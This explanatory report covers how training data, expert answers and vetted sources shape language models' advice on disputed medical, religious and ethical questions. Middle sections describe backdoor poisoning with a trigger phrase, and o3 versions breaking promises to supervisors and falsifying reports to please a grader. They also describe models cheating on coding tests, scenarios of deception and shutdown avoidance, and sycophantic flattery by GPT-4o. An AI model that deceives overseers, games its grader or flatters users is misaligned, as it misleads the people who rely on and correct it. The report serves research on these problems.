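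*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the increase. However, the prompts were adversarial, so the figure does not measure how much more often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer.

The effect of false text on the answer to a particular question depends on how much false text on that question survives the filter, how consistent it is, and how much correct text there is on the same question. The overall percentage of false text doesn't measure any of these. The filter in the worked example left 0.01% of the collection false, ten times the share that did damage in Alber and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't show that the filter is useless. The researchers chose their false text to mislead on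 medicine, whereas the 100 false documents left in the example could be wrong about 100 unrelated things, such as the date of a battle or the height of a bridge. For most of those subjects, the collection will hold many more documents that are right.

The comparison could also overstate how well the filter works. If the classifier relies on tone, the false documents it misses will tend to be calm and professional, and they may well cluster on a few claims that skilled writers promote. They would then be much more like Alber and colleagues' targeted text.

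Later work suggests that the number of malicious documents can matter more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, the largest on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In every one, 250 malicious documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. A hundred documents were not enough. This is very different from training a model to repeat a false claim about the measles vaccine, because thousands of ordinary documents contradict such a claim, while none conflict with an instruction to write gibberish.

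False beliefs seem to take more text to implant. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that implanting a false fact by fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more when the fact is implausible. At about 500 tokens each, that is one to five million tokens. If 0.01% of a trillion-token collection were false, it would contain 100 million tokens of false text, and a claim that made up a few per cent of them would reach the same quantity. The claim would have less effect there, because pretraining would mix it with far more other text.

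Nobody has a reliable way to convert between these settings. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to malicious text changes with its size and over the course of training. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting such text with clean examples during fine-tuning can strengthen its effect. Consistency among false documents probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues added thousands of documents with deliberate factual errors and saw no convincing benefit over filtering alone. They suspect this was because they had altered each document separately, so the errors didn't form one coherent false belief.

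Tian and Rizoiu tested how a coherent falsehood that had circulated in real life affects a model trained on it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The copies trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the neutral text.

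Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of them. In a second test, the passages gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson". They still led to the arrest claim in 58% of answers. A filter that only checks figures would let such passages through. The experiment was small, and the posts made up nearly 2% of the training text, far more than any one claim would in pretraining.

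### Settled falsehoods and open questions

A falsehood is suited to filtering when an expert can state it precisely, when documents that promote it look different from documents that discuss it, and when it can be checked against an outside reference. The claim that bleach cures autism, which appears on web pages selling it, meets all three conditions, as do many errors about drugs. Alber and colleagues built a safeguard that checks a model's medical answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things like drugs and diseases. The safeguard caught 92% of the harmful answers, but about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

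The claim that vaccines cause autism is just as false but harder to filter, because the model has to be able to explain it. A parent may have heard about "the study from the nineties", and a good answer would cover what that study claimed and why the journal retracted it. A filter that removed every document about the study would remove the rebuttal along with the claim. A careful developer would down-weight pages that merely repeat the claim and keep the ones that examine it.

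O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small set of documents, but fails on general tendencies, such as writing abusively or going along with harmful requests, because these draw on text from all over the collection. Models trained on text filtered for toxicity have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones, possibly because they had less chance to learn what toxic text looks like. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (2023) likewise cites a finding that training on biased text can make a model better at detecting bias. Exposure to misleading arguments may similarly help a model recognise them.

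To filter training data on an open question, designers would first have to decide which side is right, which nobody can do. A classifier trained on the view that 7-OH is a dangerous opioid would remove the 2021 study that found it acts differently from conventional opioids, and a model trained on the remaining data would overstate the risk without qualification. A classifier trained on the opposite view would remove the warnings about dependence.

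Arguments about assisted dying may contain no false statements to filter out. If a developer removed the case for legalisation from the training data, the model could no longer explain why many thoughtful people support it. The model would also be worse at arguing against legalisation, because a good objection has to answer what supporters actually say.

### Adding, correcting and labelling text

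Developers can also keep the disputed text and change what surrounds it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed editing documents or adding new ones as alternatives to removal, partly because filters remove so much text by and about marginalised groups.

The clearest evidence for adding text concerns how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts like the AI systems described in its training data. They gave models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends, for example through deception or avoiding shutdown. A model trained on unfiltered text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents, lowered the rate to 31%. Keeping everything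 and adding documents about AI systems that behave well, about 1% of the text, lowered it to 9%.

The new documents described situations similar to those in the test, which might have made the result look better than it was. But the pattern was the same on a second set of scenarios, for which the researchers had written no documents. There the rates were 40% without filtering, 22% with filtering and 6% with the added documents. Much of the difference also remained after post-training. The changes to the training data lowered average scores on tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

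This study measured a model's choices, not the accuracy of its facts, so it does not show that adding good vaccine articles would correct false beliefs about vaccines. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment comes closer to testing this. They asked their models how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then checked whether the answers fell on the wrong side of two cut-offs, 50 and 100. The answers were wrong in 86 of 96 cases after false posts, 68 of 96 after neutral text and 48 of 96 after corrected posts. Neutral text is roughly what a perfect filter would leave, and the corrected posts led to fewer wrong answers, but none of the models ended up giving the true figure of 24.

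The timing of corrections may matter too. In another of their experiments, models learned false capital cities and then trained on the correct ones. Afterwards they preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time, but scored only 11%, about chance, in a game that required using that knowledge. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88% after the same extra training. It seems safer to correct a document before a model trains on it, as InfiX-V1's developers do, than to correct the model later.

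A model that rewrites training documents can introduce errors, and on an open question its "correction" may just replace one side's view with the other's. Adding documents can slant a model as effectively as removing them. A developer can justifiably add clear explanations of the evidence on the autism claim, but people on both sides would have to check any additions about assisted dying.

Labels are less intrusive because a developer can put a line before each document that gives its source, date and type, and leave the text unchanged. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained with the content type, language, domain and source ahead of each example. The developers added these labels to make training more efficient, and some labels can do that. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models that saw a web address or a detailed quality score before each document needed 60 billion tokens to match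 ordinary training on 100 billion. Coarse labels made no noticeable difference to the speed of learning.

It is less certain that labels make advice more reliable. In an early experiment, *Taken out of context* (2023) trained a model on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news sources, along with evidence of which source had been right more often. The model learned to repeat the more reliable source's version. *MAPLE* (2026) sets up a larger test by training otherwise identical models on news articles with and without labels for web address, country and continent. Neither experiment covers a dispute in which the usually reliable source has changed its position.

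The CDC has revised its page on autism, and medical bodies object to the new version. A filter that kept text from government websites would keep the page, but one that removed text contradicting the medical consensus would delete it, and the model would then be unable to explain what the agency now says. A label could instead record the page's date, the earlier message it replaced and objections from medical bodies, but someone would have to write the label and decide whose objections to include.

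## Training a model on answers written by experts

Filtering and labelling affect what a model learns about a dispute. Later, in post-training, developers use experts' example answers and preferences to teach it how to answer questions about the dispute.

### How examples and preferences change a model

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers, using the same token-by-token prediction as pretraining. The effects carry over to questions that the examples do not cover. If many examples give the majority view among scholars and then a recognised minority view, the model becomes more likely to do the same on other topics.

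An example answer contains no information about which tempting alternatives are bad. A preference pair supplies one, because it includes a rejected answer to the same question. In a common method called Direct Preference Optimization, the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this stage and gives each answer a score:

score = constant × log (probability under the new model / probability under the frozen copy)

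Both answers start with a score of zero, and training widens the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected one's. Training depends only on this gap, so it can make both answers less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a person, a program, or another model trained to predict people's preferences. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including kinds of answer that no expert wrote.

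### From a framework to 2,782 answers

The Islamic ethics project by Sencar and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers the whole process. Its dataset is NADA (Normative Alignment Data).

The senior scholars started with a framework and refined it as they worked. It requires accurate facts, reasoning from Islamic sources where they are relevant, and a clear distinction between historical practice and religious teaching, but it does not fix a position on every question. When scholars disagree, an answer should distinguish positions with broad consensus from majority and minority views. The framework also allows for questioning assumptions in the user's wording, such as a particular idea of autonomy or harm.

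The seven experts worked in three independent teams, each led by a scholar with more than 15 years of academic experience. An expert entered a question and saw answers from three models side by side, in random order. One was a leading commercial model, and another was the model the project planned to train. The expert marked each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and the team kept the question only if at least one answer was unacceptable. This saved the experts from writing answers to questions that the models already handled well. It also means that the collection shows where the models were weak and is not a representative sample of what users ask.

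For the remaining questions, experts wrote an answer from scratch, adapted material from outside sources, revised a model's answer or approved one unchanged. About a fifth of the 2,782 final answers are word-for-word model output. Nearly all of these came from one team, which means that much of that team's contribution was selecting answers rather than writing them.

The team leads also reviewed one another's work. They left out a few questions on which reviewers could not agree, often because the question had several plausible interpretations. This made the dataset more consistent but also removed some of the cases where a model most needs an example of how to handle disagreement.

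The preference data took little extra work because the platform had already recorded which answers the experts found unacceptable. The researchers could pair each of these with an approved answer to the same question. This gave them 5,386 pairs, and in 91% of them the preferred answer came from an expert. A language model then translated the material so that every example was in both Arabic and English. Another tool looked for quotations from the Qur'an and the hadith (reports of the Prophet Muhammad's words and actions) and replaced them with verified text.

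### A blind test judged by the framework's builders

Sencar and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with about four billion parameters. The first, the baseline, went through standard post-training. The second had the expert answers added to its fine-tuning examples, and the third had both the expert answers and the preference pairs. The expert answers made up only about one in a thousand of the 2.94 million fine-tuning examples.

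The three team leads each wrote 50 new questions, and all three judged the answers to all 150 without knowing which model had produced them. They could prefer one answer, call a tie if both were good, or mark both as failures.

| Comparison | Preferred the former | Preferred the latter | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline vs expert answers | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline vs expert answers and preference pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
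| Expert answers vs expert answers and preference pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

Training on the expert answers clearly helped. The trained model beat the baseline in 78% of the judgements where assessors picked a winner. But assessors picked no winner in about a third of all judgements, and in one in seven they found both answers inadequate. The preference rate of 51.3% does not measure how often the model's advice is good.

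The benefit of the preference pairs is much less certain. In more than half of their judgements, the judges found no difference between the models with and without them. When the researchers took the majority verdict on each question, the remaining difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.166). The pairs may have added little because they cover questions whose expert answers the model had already trained on. They also seem to have caused failures on some questions that the model without them had handled adequately.

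The three assessors were not independent of the project, since they had all shaped the framework, supervised the example answers and written the test questions. They did not see the models' names, but they might still have recognised the style of answer that the project had taught. Length may also have influenced them. The model trained on expert answers averaged 340 words, compared with 152 for the baseline, and longer answers tended to win. Some of the extra length was intended, because the framework asks for context and competing views, but the test cannot show whether the assessors valued that content or just preferred longer answers.

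The three leads often disagreed about individual answers, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.142, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When comparing the baseline with the model trained on expert answers, one lead marked both answers as failures 32% of the time, and the other two about 5% and 6%. Yet overall, each lead preferred the model trained on expert answers, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than any single verdict.

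The project shows that a small expert team can teach a model a chosen framework, including its way of presenting disagreement, with little change in general test scores. It does not show that the framework is right, and a team with a worse framework could presumably use the same method just as effectively. It also does not show that people outside the framework would agree with the answers. A scholar from another Islamic school, a secular ethicist or an ordinary believer might have preferred the baseline, but none took part in the test. Sencar and colleagues do not present the dataset as a record of what Muslims believe.

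### One framework, several views or the user's choice

Training a model on one framework makes most sense when users know about that framework and want it. A Catholic hospital, for example, could reasonably offer patients a chatbot that explains the Church's teaching on refusing treatment. In a general chatbot, the same training would impose that framework on people who never asked for it, and many might not notice.

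Presenting several views suits a general audience better, but developers still have to choose which views to include, and a survey of views can also leave the question unanswered. Sencar and colleagues' experts found some answers that sounded certain where scholars disagree, and others that described disagreement at length but never reached the conclusion that the framework supported. A woman deciding whether to help her dying father seek an assisted death may get little use from five accurate summaries of ethical positions unless the answer explains what each would mean for her family. A survey of views on a political question can also be slanted.

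Letting users choose a perspective gives them more control. It works as long as the choice changes how an answer weighs values but doesn't change the facts. A parent who chooses a perspective that puts liberty first should get a different discussion of school vaccine mandates, but the same account of the evidence on vaccines and autism.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question. A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement, such as accepting a claim that needed correcting, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and described the user rather than requesting a perspective, so the experiment did not directly test the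 effect of letting users choose one. The results still give developers a reason to withhold a user's profile when the model is checking a factual claim.

A chatbot could also combine the approaches by giving everyone the same facts, presenting several views by default, and answering from within a tradition when a user asks. Data such as NADA would help with the last of these, provided the chatbot names the tradition it is following.

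### Training for approval

Training a model on experts' grades favours answers that the experts approve of, even when those answers are inaccurate. Training on example answers avoids this weakness. If a pediatrician spends two minutes scoring each answer, for example, accurate answers will usually score well, so training on the scores makes accuracy more likely. But an inaccurate answer with a confident tone and a plausible reference may also score well if the pediatrician does not look the reference up, and training would then make such answers more likely too.

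A model may eventually learn to do whatever its grader prefers, a tendency called reward-seeking. Developers can't detect this from scores alone, because a reward-seeking model behaves the same way as one that does what they intend, as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour.

To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. The documents taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and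 taught the other copy the reverse.

The documents had to describe the grader and the leadership as favouring opposite things, so that the model could not satisfy both. If a model learns only that its grader favours a certain behaviour, it may infer that users or developers favour it too, and adopt it for their sake.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often each copy broke its promise:

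| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A test about falsifying reports to regulators showed the same pattern. The pattern also appeared, on average, in neutral choices of coding style, where the influence of the grader's preference grew during training and the influence of other authorities changed little.

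Højmark and colleagues also tested models from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, whose training had led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style choice, an ordinary open model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For a different model, the average shift rose only from 2 points in the ordinary version to 15 in the one that cheated.

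These experiments mostly used short coding tasks, and the comparison over time comes from a single training run. They do not show that grading by doctors or theologians has the same effect on advice. If it did, a high score from experts would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the model might answer well only when it expected an expert to grade it. The person asking for advice usually knows less than the expert and may hope for a different answer.

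### Sycophancy in advice

Sycophancy can arise in a similar way when the approval comes from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had released the update even though expert testers had raised concerns about the model's behaviour.

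Sycophancy has continued in milder forms. Anthropic, which makes Claude, drew on about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 to study how people ask for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company reports sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An automatic classifier made these judgements, so the figures depend on how well it can distinguish flattery from appropriate support. That may be especially hard in spiritual conversations, where there are often no agreed facts to correct the user with.

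Fine-tuning on example answers can make a model sycophantic, as can training on user ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. They checked how often the models abandoned correct answers when challenged, echoed users' opinions, or flattered people who wanted personal advice. Much of the sycophancy was already present after fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the personal advice test, one model's sycophancy score rose from 53% before post-training to 84% after fine-tuning on examples.

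Experts who write example answers therefore need to watch for sycophancy too. A warm opening may suit one frightened parent, but if hundreds of answers begin the same way, the model can learn a habit of agreeing. The study does not entirely rule out preference training as a cause, however. As Yang and colleagues point out, many of the example answers came from larger models that had been through preference training.

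The choice of people who compare answers also matters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found that annotators in three large datasets favoured the more agreeable answer by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These margins are small, and agreement is often appropriate. When a user made an invalid moral claim, however, visitors to a public chatbot comparison site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In a dataset whose annotators were recruited from five countries to capture a range of values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Careful recruitment and instructions may therefore reduce the reward for flattery, although the study did not train models on these datasets to check.

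Training on targeted examples can make models less sycophantic. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in such conversations half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved in other areas. An earlier experiment suggests that a few hundred examples may be enough. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Helpfulness Backfires*, asked models to write letters telling people to avoid a brand-name drug and take its generic version instead, although both are the same drug. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied every time. The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 examples of refusing such requests. It went from refusing 12% of similar requests about cancer drugs to refusing all of them, and gave the correct reason in 79% of cases. But it complied with only 15 of 20 legitimate requests.

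Training or instructing a model to resist users can make it resist too much. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in long conversations where the user either needed correcting or deserved support. An instruction to be factual reduced sycophancy in every model, but also made the models more likely to withhold warranted support. Without the instruction, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply. A test made up of single questions, such as NADA's, would miss most of these failures. It cannot show whether a model would still describe a scholarly consensus accurately after a user had objected to it three times.

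### Weighting annotators by expertise

When developers combine many people's judgements by majority vote, a careless annotator's judgement counts as much as a leading specialist's. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, propose estimating each annotator's expertise while training the model, without prior information about who the experts are.

The method applies to questions with a fixed set of *K* possible labels. It assumes that an annotator with expertise *e*, between 0 and 1, either gives the label that the model would predict or guesses at random. If the model gives a label probability *P*, the annotator will choose it with probability

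*e* × *P* + (1 − *e*) / *K*

The software adjusts the model and its estimate of each annotator's expertise together to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. For example, an annotator might choose "forbidden" over "permissible" when the model gives "forbidden" a probability of 0.2. The formula gives that choice a probability of 0.23 if the annotator's expertise is 0.9, and 0.47 if it is 0.1. Because the lower expertise makes the choice more probable, the software lowers its estimate of the annotator's expertise. This reduces the label's influence on the model, which is about 78% of its usual level at an expertise of 0.9 and about 4% at 0.1.

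This works well when some annotators are simply unreliable. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on three sets of real labels from people of widely varying accuracy, who had judged whether comments were attacks, whether comments were toxic, or whether film reviews were positive. REALM outperformed every competing method in all 12 comparisons, beating the best of them by an average of 2.9 percentage points. It also helped in most simulations, including some with one reliable annotator and two who were usually wrong. The models were small and chose from fixed labels, so the results may not apply to long written advice.

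Disagreement over values violates the method's main assumption. The formula raises an annotator's estimated expertise whenever the model gives that person's label a probability above 1/*K*, and lowers it otherwise. The estimate therefore measures agreement with what the model has learned so far, which is a reasonable guide to expertise if the model is converging on the truth. But if seven scholars follow one school and three follow another, the model will probably learn the majority's answers first. It will then treat the other three as if they were guessing at random, even if they apply their own school's reasoning perfectly. With majority voting, the vote counts would at least show that three people disagreed.

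Something similar could happen with the three NADA team leads. The lead who rejected both answers in 32% of judgements may have been careless, noticed faults that the others missed, or applied a higher standard. An algorithm given only the verdicts cannot distinguish between these possibilities, but the leads could explain their reasons to one another.

Ghiasvand and colleagues limit their claim to disagreements that come from differences in reliability, where there is a correct answer to recover. Developers can sometimes turn a dispute over values into a question of that kind. For example, "Should this family withdraw treatment?" may not have an answer that specialists can check, but developers could ask instead, "What does this school of Islamic law teach about withdrawing treatment?" That question does have one, so weighting by expertise makes sense. REALM can also estimate expertise separately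 for each task, so a doctor's labels could count heavily on prognosis and lightly on religious law.

Other methods preserve disagreement on questions that remain disputed. Some models predict each annotator's label separately. In jury learning, the developer chooses the mix of annotators that the model's answer should reflect, such as equal numbers from each school of thought. The developer must then justify that choice, because estimates of expertise cannot settle which mix is right.

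## Restricting answers to vetted sources

Expert training changes how a model answers, but the model still relies on what it learned in training unless the developer gives it sources to consult. In medicine and law, companies sell tools that search only a library of approved sources, such as peer-reviewed journals or court decisions. The best known in medicine is OpenEvidence, which is free for American clinicians and makes money from advertising. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on a *JAMA* study of the tool's use, reports that more than 950,000 clinicians asked it 271 million questions in two and a half years. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of the questions were outside the doctor's own field, where a doctor is least able to spot a bad answer.

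### From the library to the citation

The developer first chooses a library of sources for the tool to use. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues note in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* that OpenEvidence uses content from partners including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. Siau (2025), in *Please stay seated*, argues that experts need to filter such material because the medical literature contains flawed studies, invalid abstracts and guidelines that contradict one another. An expert can remove a flawed study, but conflicting guidelines are harder to handle because keeping only one means taking a side before anyone asks a question. Even a sound library can hold little evidence on a topic. On 7-OH it would hold mostly animal and tissue studies, and a tool that has to answer from them may overstate what they show about people.

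Next comes the search. Software splits each document into passages and turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. It does the same with the question. A common measure of how well a question *q* matches a passage *p* treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This measures whether two texts are about similar things, so a passage that calls a drug safe in pregnancy can score almost the same as one that calls it unsafe, and a guideline for adults may match a question about a child. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Eric Oermann, who directs a health AI laboratory at the hospital system NYU Langone, makes the general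 point that these tools can retrieve the wrong references.

The model receives only the top-ranked passages, so the ranking matters as much as the search. Ranking by similarity to a doctor's question may put a small trial that uses the same words above a large review that doesn't. Favouring recent papers from prestigious journals can push an old trial far down the list, even if nobody has needed to repeat it.

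A model can still write a bad answer when it has the right passages. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on Chinese-language material and scored their answers from 0 to 1 on how well they matched criteria linked to medical sources. Every model scored at least 0.975 on knowledge of guidelines, but the best score on realistic laboratory cases was 0.447. The models were fairly good at picking out the important facts about the patient (0.770 on average) but poor at matching evidence to them (0.165) or making a recommendation (0.160). A doctor who asks what a guideline recommends may therefore get a much better answer than one who asks what to do for a patient with kidney disease who already takes two other drugs.

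Finally, the tool attaches citations. A vetted library makes invented references much less likely, since every entry in it exists. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations OpenEvidence gave for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the cited papers supported the claims, so a real paper about a different group of patients would have passed.

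Small failure rates add up over these stages. If each of the five worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work for only 77% of questions.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

In June 2026, two groups of researchers published comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues posted an early version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in December 2025. That version used two public tests, and no clinician graded the answers. *Nature Medicine* published a heavily revised version on 12 June 2026, with newer models and a third test. The revised version covered OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot of a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to.

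The first test used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The second test used 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with grading rubrics written by physicians. GPT scored 88.0% on this test, and the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

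For the third test, the researchers took 100 questions that NYU Langone's clinicians had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. The study's *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' objections and the authors' replies, gives these averages:

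| System | Average score (1 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overviews | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The clinical tools did no better than the free summaries at the top of a Google search. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models declined 1% to 3%. The physicians flagged harmful content and invented claims at similar rates for every system.

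Three days later, by Palmer's account, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison. Within two weeks they had published *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June, which a language model had lightly reworded to remove identifying details. Each of 149 physicians saw questions from their own specialty, each with unlabelled answers from two of four systems, and chose the better answer on five dimensions. OpenEvidence came first on all five.

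OpenEvidence's margin for accuracy, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, was 24.7 percentage points. This does not mean that 24.7% more of its answers were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had margins close to zero, and GPT-5.5 had a margin of −21.1. Many of the wins were slight, and OpenEvidence's margin fell to 9.6 when Feng and colleagues counted only answers that a physician had called "much better".

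| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Source of real questions | 100 from NYU Langone's internal GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Physician graders | 12 | 149, matched by specialty |
| Scoring of real questions | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
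| Access to the clinical tools | By hand, through a browser | Through a programming interface |

### What the referees objected to

One referee called the first version of Vishwanath and colleagues' study circular because OpenAI had built HealthBench, an OpenAI model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model scored highest. The researchers replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies and added the test with physicians. The referee welcomed both changes but pointed out that the panel consisted of the same three models the study was testing. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers agree that readers should treat the physicians' scores as the main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

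The referees also worried that general models might have seen the public test questions in training. The 100 hospital questions avoid this problem because nobody had published them. The referees objected that the researchers typed questions into the clinical tools' websites but reached the general models through programming interfaces, which avoid a website's hidden instructions and length limits. The researchers replied that the clinical tools offered no other access. They declined a suggestion to match the length and format of the answers, arguing that layout is part of what a doctor gets from a product.

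The researchers collected OpenEvidence's answers to the two public tests in September 2025 but accessed the general models in February 2026. Companies release new models every few months, so that gap could account for part of the difference in results. But the researchers asked all the systems the 100 hospital questions in February.

The study concluded that OpenEvidence's weakness was "communication, not knowledge", because it scored lowest on clarity. But the study's table of errors suggests that communication was not the only problem, since OpenEvidence's answers also left out important clinical content. The table sorts physicians' written comments on low-scoring answers into categories, and OpenEvidence received 52 of the 153 entries, more than any other system. Of these, 13 concerned disorganised answers, 15 concerned incomplete clinical content and 12 concerned the omission of something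 critical to safety. The counts are only suggestive, because the comments were optional and the researchers devised the categories afterwards.

### Why the results differ

Both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which clearly beat OpenEvidence in one and lost to it in the other, so newer general models cannot explain the reversal.

Differences in the questions are a better explanation. In each study, the questions came from people who had chosen to use the kind of system that won. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while the questions in Feng and colleagues' study were far longer. Doctors may also use different tools for different problems. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second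 opinion on a tricky case.

But the source of the questions cannot fully explain the different results, since both groups also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence scored at least 14 percentage points below every general model on Vishwanath and colleagues' sample, but had a positive accuracy margin of 14.1 on Feng and colleagues' sample of 187 questions. The remaining differences are the version of OpenEvidence and the grading. Feng and colleagues tested a version about nine months newer. They had physicians choose between two answers, while Vishwanath and colleagues had AI models check HealthBench answers against rubrics.

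The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study had weaknesses as judges. They spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison. Longer answers tended to win on accuracy, although OpenEvidence still had a margin of 17.2 when its answer was shorter. Its largest margin, 38.8, was for source quality, but the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without citations and had to infer the quality of the sources from what the text said about them. A separate group who saw the citations gave OpenEvidence a larger margin, 59.3, though the citation style may have revealed which system they were reading.

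Both studies also have awkward commercial connections. OpenEvidence helped plan Feng and colleagues' data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 1.8% responded, and about half of those who finished already had OpenEvidence accounts. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which, so deliberate manipulation of the analysis is unlikely. OpenEvidence's margin was also positive among physicians who did not use it (22.6, compared with 33.8 among those who did). But none of this corrects for a sample of doctors who were unusually willing to answer OpenEvidence's email.

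OpenEvidence accused the NYU group of a conflict of interest and asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper. Spichak reports that, according to the company, the group had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Oermann replied that the group had disclosed its interests as the journal required. Even if the accusation were true, it would not explain why all twelve physicians preferred the general models without knowing which system had produced each answer.

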